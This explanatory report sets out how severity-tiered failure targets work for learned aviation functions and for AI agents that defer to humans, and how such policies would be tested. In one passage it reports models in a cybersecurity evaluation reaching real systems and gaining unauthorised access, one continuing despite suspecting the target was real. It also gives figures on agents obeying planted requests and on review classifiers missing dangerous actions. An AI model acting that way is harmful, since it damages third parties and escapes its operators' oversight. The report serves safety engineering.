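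1. The functional hazard assessment rates a missing or false warning as minor, because pilots look out for the signs themselves. The target is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree gives part of this allowance, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to the detector's failure to confirm a sign.
3. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit falls to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each.
4. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms it if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore misses a sign if the network fails on 7 or more.
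5. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 7 or more misses follows from the binomial formula. That chance reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124.
6. To leave a margin, Pai requires p to be at most 0.1.

The formula in step 5 adds up the ways of getting each number of misses that is too high:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

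Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. If the errors are independent, a system that requires several detections therefore misses about one sign in 20,000, even though its network fails on one image in ten.

Engineers cannot know the network's true error rate, so they estimate it from test images. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average from a sample is likely to be from the true average. To keep the chance of an error larger than ε below δ, the number of independent images must be at least:

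n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, which gives a sample of 26,393 images. Halving ε would quadruple that number. The bound is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of inputs, and Pai notes that other methods could justify a smaller sample. But the images must be independent, so a thousand pictures of the same sign do not count as a thousand samples, and they must represent the conditions of real use.

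The derivation assumes that the camera works, data arrive intact, and nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. It also leaves out false warnings, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

The most important assumption is that errors on the 12 images are independent, but Pai says they are not. At 30 knots, the highest taxiing speed in the example, an aircraft covers about 46 metres during a pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking hard. The system has to detect signs from no more than 85 metres away, so it has only about 1.2 seconds to collect its images, and very little changes in that time.

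Suppose the network never detects one sign in a hundred, perhaps because the sign is dirty, and misses the others in about 9% of images. Its average miss rate is 10%, so it meets the requirement in step 6. But it fails to confirm at least one sign in a hundred, which is fifty times the limit.

Pai replies that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic, correlated images. This answers the objection only if they test how often the system misses a sign altogether, because the per-image miss rate can hide correlated misses. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs takes about 15,000 separate encounters without a miss, which is a large but feasible test programme.

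Safety engineers raise a more basic objection, that a learned function is software and so has no place in a fault tree. The standards committee for machine learning in aviation takes a similar view in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of its draft standard. The committee says that a model in service is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Pai argues that wrong outputs have a long-run frequency because the inputs vary, much as Butler and Finelli argued for software errors. Pai's approach seems better suited to a network that everyone expects to be wrong on some images. The committee itself describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. EASA also wants the safety assessment to use performance figures, although it concedes that relating probability in machine learning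 to safety analysis is still difficult.

### The 2024 braking study

Pai took the braking example from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They had already done the hazard assessment and built a fault tree. They allowed a much weaker network. Their system needs only 5 detections in 12 images, and the network may miss the sign in up to 19% of images.

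They reached that figure with the Poisson distribution, a common approximation for rare events, and acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. Pai considers the justification weak. Under the binomial formula, their settings would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit in step 3.

Accepting 5 detections instead of 6 also makes false warnings more likely. If the network wrongly detected a sign in a tenth of images that contained none, the chance of a false confirmation in any 12 such images would rise about eightfold, from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻³, even if its errors were independent. Engineers therefore need a limit for false warnings before they can choose the threshold.

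Pai also corrected the fault tree. The 2024 study had treated a missing warning as equivalent to losing the warning function, but a warning can fail to appear while all the equipment is working. This is the most typical failure of a learned function, and an analyst who lists only broken equipment will miss it.

### A learned runway detector

Durand and colleagues apply the standard process to landing by camera, a more demanding task. Durand and Dubois worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. In their design, a network finds the corners of the runway in each image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. This position supplements guidance from satellite navigation and the radio beams of an instrument landing system.

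Their illustrative hazard assessment gives each function a limit per approach. The last column adds the airliner targets for comparison:

| Function | Failure | Severity class | Limit per approach | Airliner target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide attitude | Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Provide location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Provide heading | Heading lost | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
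| Determine height above ground | Estimate lost | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Detect the runway (learned) | Runway not detected | Major | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |

The limits cover only the landing phase, so the last two columns are directly comparable if each flight makes one approach. Four rows match the airliner targets. The learned function's limit is ten times looser, and Durand and colleagues do not explain why. Small aeroplanes can qualify for more lenient targets, but that would not explain why only one row differs.

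The row also covers only the detector missing a runway. Misplacing one could be worse, because it could give the aircraft a false position, and the table rates a wrong latitude as hazardous. An assessor would want a separate row for that failure.

Durand and colleagues estimate the failure rate using Bayesian safety validation. This method fits a statistical model to simulation results, uses it to predict where the detector will fail, and concentrates further tests around the boundary between success and failure. It then weights the failures by how often each condition is expected to occur. In the example, the conditions vary only in distance from the runway and angle of descent. After 33 rounds, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit.

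Durand and colleagues stopped the calculation early to show what an applicant could do after missing the target. One remedy is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet 10⁻⁴, though they report no separate estimate for that range. The claim depends on the statistical model being accurate in a region with few simulated tests and on the simulator reproducing real failures. They recommend checking both with flight tests.

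The estimate and the limit also measure different things. The calculation draws a distance and an angle at random, so it gives the chance that the detector fails at a random point in an approach. But every approach passes through the whole range of distances, so if the detector always failed in one short stretch, every approach would include a failure even though the estimated chance was small. An applicant would have to define how long a failure must last to matter, then count the approaches that contain such a failure instead of individual points.

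The final test set contains 3,488 images from only nine real flights, so it provides much less evidence than the number of images suggests. If each flight made one approach and the detector worked every time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability would be about 0.28 per approach. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. The team did keep images from the same landing out of both the training set and the test set, so a network could not score well just because it had trained on the landings used to test it.

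### Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

Given these limits on the evidence, engineers try to design the aircraft so that less depends on the network. The simplest way is to use a learned function only where a wrong output does little harm, as with the taxiway warning. The manufacturer must show that every kind of wrong output has only mild effects, and that pilots will keep looking for signs after months of reliable warnings. EASA wants tests to verify that users can still oversee the system.

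The mild rating applies only to the assessed use. If the same detector could apply the brakes, a false detection after the aircraft passes the decision speed would have the same effect as the S18's uncommanded braking, which is catastrophic. The manufacturer would have to show that something outside the network, such as a speed limit enforced by conventional software, prevents the detector from applying the brakes during takeoff.

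An independent conventional monitor can make a learned function usable for more severe conditions. Suppose a runway detector gives a misleading position once in 1,000 approaches and the resulting condition is hazardous. To meet the 10⁻⁷ target, the monitor may miss at most one misleading position in 10,000. The manufacturer has to demonstrate that rate on the network's actual errors, and would need about 30,000 of them, with none missed, to do so at 95% confidence. Simulation could supply that many, if the simulated errors resemble those in flight.

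The monitor must also not fail on the same images as the network. Xwing's design checks the network's confidence, the geometry of the runway corners and sudden jumps in position. All three checks rely on the network's output, so they might not catch the error if the network mistakes a taxiway with neat corners for a runway. A comparison with satellite navigation could expose the error because it uses separate information. EASA warns that duplicating a function improves reliability only if the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated.

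Restricting the operating conditions works best when conventional instruments can measure the boundary. An aircraft can easily determine whether it is within 2 nautical miles of a runway, but determining whether an image differs in some important way from the training images is much harder. EASA treats this as a separate problem for functions that process images or language. The manufacturer has to show that the function performs well enough inside the boundary, that the aircraft detects when it crosses the boundary, and that something safe then takes over.

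Xwing narrowed the conditions in another way by training its detector on runways at all 65 airports its cargo airline served, and at alternate airports for diversions. That should improve performance at those airports, but it doesn't show that the detector works at others. Conditions can also change after approval, so EASA wants manufacturers to decide in advance which data to record in service and which values would show that their assumptions no longer hold. It also suggests finding the conditions where errors concentrate, which would not show up in an average.

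Handing control to the crew requires the most from the rest of the design. The manufacturer must show that the system recognises the problem, that the warning reaches the crew, and that they can act in time. The same checks apply to crew action after an equipment failure, but the first is harder to pass here. A failed computer may stop sending data, whereas a network that misses a sign produces an ordinary output that means "no sign". The crew can take over only if another source of information contradicts that output. EASA (2026) says in a regional conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

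### The rules in 2026

European rules for learned functions are still in preparation. EASA's main guidance is a concept paper that classifies applications by the role of the person using them. Level 1 covers assistance to people, level 2 covers cooperation between people and AI, and level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention during operation. These levels are separate from severity, which EASA limits through development assurance levels. In Issue 02, EASA says it will at first accept no learned component that contains items at development assurance level A or B. The most stringent level it will accept is therefore C, which corresponds to major failure conditions.

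The latest draft, Proposed Issue 03, adds level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention any change to the limit on assurance levels.

A separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn the guidance on AI trustworthiness into detailed specifications, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on it. The proposed text is generic. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to individual fields of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the first proposal but does not mention the second.

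The US FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It sets out principles and plans but does not give manufacturers a way to show compliance. It distinguishes functions that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards, and it favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

The most detailed requirements will probably come from ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together. A manufacturer will still have to do a functional hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if the assessment results in a required assurance level above C.

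| Document | Status | Learned functions covered | Highest level for a learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Assistance and cooperation | C (major) |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August | Adds advanced automation and more techniques | No change announced |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of 10 November 2025 | AI trustworthiness in general | None given in EASA's summary |
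| FAA roadmap | Plan, 2024 | Learned and still-learning functions | None set |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft in August 2025 | Functions trained on labelled examples and fixed before use | C (major) |

The publication date of the joint standard has been uncertain. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June, while EUROCAE's list of deliverables had given a target of 31 December 2026. A manufacturer should check which version is current before planning a project around it. The first issue excludes human factors, so it will be of little help to a manufacturer whose safety case depends on the crew taking over.

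The level C limit applies to the learned part, so some systems with severe failure conditions may still be able to include one. ARP4754A allows one member of an independent pair to be at level A and the other at level C. A learned runway detector paired with a conventional level A monitor might therefore be allowed at level C, even if an undetected error would be catastrophic. EASA rules out lowering the levels of items inside a learned component, but allows different components to have different levels. A manufacturer would still have to convince the authority that the monitor is independent.

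## Setting severity-tiered targets for an AI system that can defer

Aircraft engineers can often keep a learned function away from decisions where a mistake would be severe. This is harder with an AI agent, which uses a language model and software tools to carry out tasks, because the same agent may both rename files and delete databases. A deference policy sets which decisions the agent takes alone, which it asks about and which it hands over. Designers can build such a policy by following roughly the same sequence as an aircraft safety assessment.

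A hypothetical agent maintains a hospital's computer systems and makes a million decisions a year, a thousand of which could be catastrophic if the agent got them wrong.

### What to count

Aviation targets are probabilities per flight hour. For an AI agent, designers could set targets per hour, per task or per decision. The hour is a poor unit because a faster computer fits more decisions into it. At 1,000 decisions an hour, an agent that just meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per decision fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Tasks vary too much, from looking up a phone number to a week of programming. The decision is usually the best unit because the agent either acts or asks at each one. Designers can then multiply the failure probability per decision by the number of decisions in a year to tell an operator, such as a hospital, how many failures to expect.

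Developers also have to keep trivial decisions from diluting the failure rate. If they counted every file the agent reads as a decision, the rate per decision might fall tenfold with no gain in safety. Aviation analysts face the same problem with failures that can happen only during landing, and they are not allowed to spread that risk over hours of cruising. A sensible count for an agent includes only decisions that change something or send information somewhere.

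The targets should limit the probability that the agent takes a harmful action without review. A correct payment made without asking may break a rule, but it does no harm, and a mistaken payment does no harm if a person stops it. A fault tree would therefore join the wrong choice and the missing review with an AND gate, because the failure requires both. If the agent chooses wrongly in 1% of cases and fails to ask in 2%, and the two are independent, the probability of failure is 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. But an agent that misreads an instruction may choose the wrong action and fail to ask for the same reason. If it failed to ask every time it chose wrongly, the probability would be 1%.

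A person may also review a harmful action and approve it. That failure depends on the reviewer, so it needs its own allowance.

### Sorting actions by severity

Designers next classify each kind of action by its worst credible effect and by whether anyone could undo it in time. They consider only credible effects because otherwise some far-fetched chain of events would put almost every action in the most severe class. Timing matters because a backup of the medication records is little help if nurses have already given the wrong doses overnight.

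Several proposals grade agents on similar grounds. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates an agent as low, medium or high on reversibility, authority to act, human supervision and other dimensions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses similar factors but keeps severity and likelihood apart. Whether people can recover from a harm affects its severity, while the number of steps between human checks affects the probability of a harmful action. For example, close supervision makes an agent less likely to delete a database but doesn't make the loss less serious. This separation is closer to aviation practice, where engineers classify severity before they consider likelihood.

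Both schemes grade whole agents, which helps an organisation decide how much scrutiny each one needs. A deference policy has to grade individual actions, because otherwise one dangerous permission would force the hospital's agent to ask about everything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a three-tier version in which the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies the user of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before high-risk, irreversible or expensive ones. The guide adds that software could learn the boundaries between tiers from the user's habits, for example by no longer asking about web searches that the user always approves. This is reasonable for web searches but could be dangerous for deletions, because a hundred approved deletions are weak evidence about the one that would be catastrophic.

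A harmful action can also consist of steps that look harmless one at a time, just as mild failure conditions on an aircraft can combine into a severe one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. If the agent chains several commands together, or writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the whole sequence would do.

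Designers cannot count on agents to become more careful as the stakes rise. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of 16 models with planted requests, graded by severity. When the request came from someone other than the person who had set the task, agents complied in 45.9% of runs if the action was reversible and 44.8% if it moved money or credentials.

### A target and a threshold for each class

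The table gives invented figures for the hospital's agent. Designers choose the target, and the last two columns follow from it.

| Severity class | Example of a wrong action | Decisions a year | Target per decision | Failures allowed a year | Error rate allowed within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Renames a temporary file | 884,000 | None | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Cancels a reminder that staff can resend | 100,000 | 10⁻² | 10,000 | 10% |
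| Major | Takes the appointment system offline for an hour | 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 1% |
| Hazardous | Cuts one ward off from its patient records overnight | 5,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Catastrophic | Corrupts the doses in every patient's medication record | 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |

For the catastrophic class, a target of 10⁻⁸ per decision allows one failure per century at one hospital, but ten per year if 1,000 hospitals use the same agent. Designers therefore need to start from the total harm allowed across all copies of the agent and divide it among the decisions. They cannot simply adopt aviation's 10⁻⁹, which British regulators derived from the accident rate of airliners and an assumed number of failure conditions.

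The threshold determines how confident the agent must be before it acts alone in each class. A class's error rate is the share of decisions the agent makes alone multiplied by its error rate on those decisions. The limit for major actions is 1%, so an agent that takes 80% of them alone can be wrong on up to 1.25% of those. If the agent's confidence is a useful guide to its accuracy, a higher threshold reduces both the share it takes alone and its error rate on that share, but the agent asks more questions.

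To meet the target for catastrophic actions, an agent that made every decision alone could be wrong at most once in 100,000 decisions. The hospital makes only 1,000 such decisions a year, so it could not confirm an error rate that low from experience in any reasonable time. The practical choice is never to let the agent act alone on these decisions.

Designers should also not read a model's confidence score as a probability. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a system that grants agents up to 15 permissions in three risk tiers. The recommended settings require a score of 0.8 for the riskiest tier, 0.6 for the middle one and 0.4 for the safest. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being right, one grant in five at that threshold would be wrong. The tiers make dangerous permissions harder to obtain but do not limit how often the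 system grants them wrongly. For that, the paper sets one standard for the whole system, which includes an average precision of at least 0.90 across permissions. The system could meet that average with a precision of only 0.5 on one permission if the other 14 averaged 0.93.

Instead of setting targets, a designer could compare costs. If a review costs $2 and a mistake would cost $2 million, the agent should ask for a review whenever its chance of error is above one in a million. This works well for ordinary business losses. In a hospital, someone would have to put a price on a patient's death. Unlike a target, the rule also sets no ceiling on the number of deaths if the agent makes enough profitable decisions, although whoever chooses a target is still weighing deaths against costs.

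### Why one error bound is not enough

Suppose the hospital accepts an agent with a proven error rate of at most 1% across all its decisions. This marginal guarantee permits 10,000 errors in a million decisions, so an agent could get all 1,000 catastrophic decisions wrong, along with 9,000 others, and still comply. The catastrophic class is only 0.1% of the total, so complete failure there adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate.

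A conditional guarantee limits the error rate within each class. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the example of a medical classifier that should be 95% accurate for patients with cancer and, separately, for patients without it.

Aviation's targets are tiered by severity but are not conditional guarantees. They limit how often a catastrophic event happens per flight hour, without limiting how often the aircraft fails once a dangerous situation has arisen. For an agent, a target per decision can amount to a strict limit within the class or to no limit at all, depending on how common the dangerous decisions are:

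| Share of decisions that could be catastrophic | Target per decision | Error rate allowed within the class |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| One in a million | 10⁻⁸ | 1% |
| One in a billion | 10⁻⁸ | 100% |

In the last row, an agent that failed every time would cause a catastrophe once in a billion decisions, a tenth of the rate the target allows. This might be tolerable if dangerous cases arose by chance. But an attacker who learns that the agent always fails in a certain situation can create that situation on purpose, so it would no longer be rare.

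A conditional limit has the opposite weakness, because it lets the expected number of failures grow with the number of decisions in the class. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 10⁻⁵ on decisions where an error would be catastrophic. If it makes 1,000 of these decisions a year, the expected number of failures is 0.01. If the hospital gives the agent more responsibility and it makes a million, the expected number is 10, although the agent is as accurate as before. Designers therefore need both a limit per decision and a limit within the class. Aircraft designers also have to meet two requirements, a probability limit and a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

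### When the agent gets the severity wrong

These limits protect the hospital only if the agent puts each decision in the right class. Suppose it always asks about decisions it recognises as catastrophic, and the reviewers never make a mistake. If it mistakes 1% of catastrophic decisions for major ones, and is wrong on 1% of the decisions it takes in that class, its error rate on catastrophic decisions is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, it could misclassify at most 0.1% of catastrophic decisions. If it put them in the class with no safety effect, which has no error limit, the error rate could be far higher.

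Conformal prediction can help to control these mistakes. It is a statistical method that gives each new case a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Here the labels would be severity classes, and the agent would ask whenever the set included "catastrophic". The standard version gives a marginal guarantee. If X is the case, Y is its true class, C(X) is the set and α is the chosen error rate, then:

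P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 1%, the set could still leave out the right label for every catastrophic decision. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, study a stronger version that gives the same guarantee for each class c:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = c) ≥ 1 − α

To obtain this guarantee, designers sort past cases by their true class and calibrate each class separately, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. For the catastrophic class, they would:

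1. Collect n past cases that were truly catastrophic.
2. Give each one a score for how poorly it fits the label "catastrophic".
3. Put the scores in ascending order and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. Keep the label for any new case whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The method needs at least 1 ÷ α − 1 past cases of each class, or it will include that class in every set, according to *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025). To keep misclassification to 0.1%, the hospital would need at least 999 catastrophic examples. With fewer, its agent would ask about every decision. Small samples also make the error rate actually achieved vary more from one set of past cases to another, according to *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026).

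Ding and colleagues deal with the shortage by grouping classes whose scores behave alike and calibrating each group together. This worked well on image collections with up to 1,000 classes. It is less suitable for severity classes, because good results on major decisions could hide poor results on catastrophic ones in the same group. All these guarantees also assume that new cases resemble past ones, which may not be true when an attacker chooses the cases.

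Even a well-calibrated agent can misjudge severity if it has the wrong facts about its situation. Anthropic disclosed such a case in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The company tests its models by having them attack fictional targets. It had told the models they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding with a testing partner, they did. In six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, models reached real computers, mostly treated them as part of the exercise, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

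Breaking into a computer has no safety effect in a sealed simulation but can do serious harm outside one. An agent falsely told that its environment was sealed would have chosen the wrong class even if it had applied the severity table correctly. A monitor given the same description might have made the same mistake, so the false description is a possible shared cause of failure. Designers can reduce this risk by classifying such actions as though the isolation might fail, unless something outside the agent, such as a test of the network connection, confirms that the environment is sealed.

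Noticing the error did not always help either. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older one continued even though it recognised that it was probably attacking a real system.

### The price of asking

If the agent recognises every catastrophic decision and always asks about it, the hospital's staff review 1,000 decisions a year, or 0.1% of the total. If it also flags 2% of the other 999,000 decisions by mistake, staff review another 19,980, which raises the share to 2.1%. At two minutes each, the annual work rises from 33 hours to about 700. About 95% of the requests are then false alarms, so the hospital would save far more time by improving the agent's judgement of severity than by shortening the list of catastrophic actions.

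Designers should therefore treat needless deferral as a failure with its own target. A deferral is needless when the agent stops to ask about a decision that the policy allows it to make alone, and the hospital might limit these deferrals to 0.5% of such decisions. Most would be a nuisance, but some could be severe. If malware is spreading between wards, it may reach the whole hospital while the agent waits for permission to disconnect an infected computer, so the hazard assessment should list delay separately and give it its own severity class.

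People may also remove the safeguard if the system asks too many questions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how frustrated users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, switched to a mode without restrictions or wrote rules that allowed almost any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. The FAA similarly argued that strict targets can make useful equipment too expensive for owners of small aeroplanes, who may then go without it.

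*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate to reduce this "approval fatigue". The software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends only the rest to a person. OpenAI's version sends the rest to another agent. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex carried out 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside a restricted area where it needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the reviewing agent approved 713 of them. Of the seven it denied, Codex found a safer alternative to four and stopped to ask the user about three. These numbers measure how much interruption the system avoids, but not whether all 713 approvals were right.

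Anthropic's classifier shows how much safety a developer may give up for fewer interruptions. It has a quick first stage that tends to block, followed by a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one blocked:

| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column of results comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The second is much less certain because it comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For irreversible actions, a tiered policy could rely on the first stage alone and accept more needless blocking.

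### Proofs about asking for help

Mathematicians have studied a related problem, in which an agent can ask a mentor for help while it learns. In most learning theory, the goal is for the average error rate to approach zero, on the assumption that the agent can make up for any mistake later. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors in its first million decisions and 10,000 in its first hundred million. By that standard it is succeeding, because its error rate has fallen from 0.1% to 0.01%, but if the errors are irreparable, it has caused 10,000 catastrophes.

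Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore work with the total risk. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding it for all T rounds is the product:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

They compare this product with the one the mentor would achieve. As T grows, the agent's result should approach the mentor's, and the agent should ask the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds.

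Their first result is negative. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. To do better, they assume that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, the loss of safety from using the action for another situation x′ must be at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations:

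|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

They also assume that, if no mistake were catastrophic, the agent could learn how the mentor makes decisions. They give an algorithm that achieves both aims under these conditions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that also has to do its job well in a world where some actions permanently rule out others.

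Learning can be slow. In the 2025 result, the bound on the agent's total shortfall against the mentor grows in proportion to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features, the exponent is about 0.95, so, ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall per decision falls by only about half over the first million decisions.

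The proofs support asking in unfamiliar situations, but they do not supply targets. The 2024 model includes only one kind of harm, catastrophe, and its standard for the agent is the mentor's performance instead of an acceptable probability. In a hospital whose staff often made catastrophic mistakes, an agent could meet that standard and still make them often.

### What developers do now

OpenAI and Anthropic already apply stricter rules to more consequential actions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites for a user, to ask before any action that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of relevant test cases, though OpenAI thinks flaws in the test made this figure too low. For three critical kinds of action, the rates were 99.9% or 100%. OpenAI also trained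 the agent to refuse some high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, and it refused 89% of them in tests. On sensitive websites, the software paused if the user stopped watching.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol scores of 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communications and 0.93 for other confirmations. The first two scores are higher than the third, as they should be under a tiered policy, but the card sets no minimum score for any category. If 0.98 means that the model failed to ask for confirmation on 2% of transactions, and if its errors are independent of whether it asks, it could meet a limit of 10⁻⁵ only by choosing the wrong transaction at most once in 2,000 times.

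OpenAI's written rules for reviewing Codex's actions also take severity into account. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent should block leaks of private data, lasting reductions in security, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. In tests with artificial cases, the agent stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI says the system does not guarantee security.

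Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions by severity, from 0 (a local action that the user can reverse) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Flagged sessions are unusual, so these percentages do not give the rate of severe harm per action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar relative comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 simulated tasks.

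None of these proposals or practices sets a maximum probability of harm that falls as severity rises:

| Source | What varies with severity | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The agent treats irreparable harm separately | Grades of harm and a numerical target |
| Ding and colleagues | Nothing, since every class gets the same error limit | A stricter limit for worse classes |
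| *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* | The confidence needed to grant a permission | An error limit for each tier |
| OpenAI, system cards | Rules and measured confirmation rates | A required rate for each kind of action |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Rules and measured harm | A permitted rate for each level of harm |

Class-conditional conformal prediction is the easiest to adapt because each class already has its own cut-off. A designer could choose a smaller α for a more severe class if it has enough examples. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) takes a different approach, similar to development assurance levels. It requires formal safety analysis and independent attack testing for critical uses, while low-risk uses may need only a self-assessment.

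For some actions, it may be better to remove the agent's ability to act than to set a target nobody can check. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends this for irreversible harm beyond what an organisation is willing to risk. The agent either lacks the necessary permission or has to use a separate route with its own authorisation. The FAA likewise prescribes design features for evacuation equipment instead of a probability target. In the hospital, the agent might be able to read medication records but not change them, and a pharmacist would approve each change in another system. The hospital would then not need to know how often the agent is wrong about doses. But the restriction covers only the dangers that designers thought of, and the agent could still cause the same harm indirectly, for example by restoring an old copy of the whole database.

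## Testing whether a deference policy meets its targets

A hospital that doesn't want to remove the agent's access to medication records could require a person to approve each change the agent proposes. The hospital would then need evidence that this arrangement meets its limit of 10⁻⁵ for critical decisions, those that could be catastrophic if they went wrong. Suppose this limit covers every harmful action the agent carries out, including those a reviewer approved.

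### How much testing each limit needs

By the zero-failure bound used for aircraft, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 critical decisions without an error. Only 0.1% of the agent's decisions are critical, so it would make 300 million decisions in ordinary use before that many critical ones came up. Looser limits need proportionately less evidence:

| Limit for critical decisions | Error-free critical decisions needed | All decisions in that time | Time at one hospital | Time at 1,000 hospitals | Expert checking, at ten minutes each |
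|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 300,000 | 4 months | 3 hours | 50 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 million | 3 years | 1 day | 500 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 30 million | 30 years | 11 days | 5,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 300 million | 300 years | 4 months | 50,000 hours |

One hospital can test a limit of 10⁻² within months. It could test 10⁻³ in three years if the agent didn't change during that time. A supplier with many customers could test 10⁻⁴. For 10⁻⁵, the checking alone would take one expert about 28 years, or 28 experts about a year. A large company could afford that once, but probably not for every new version.

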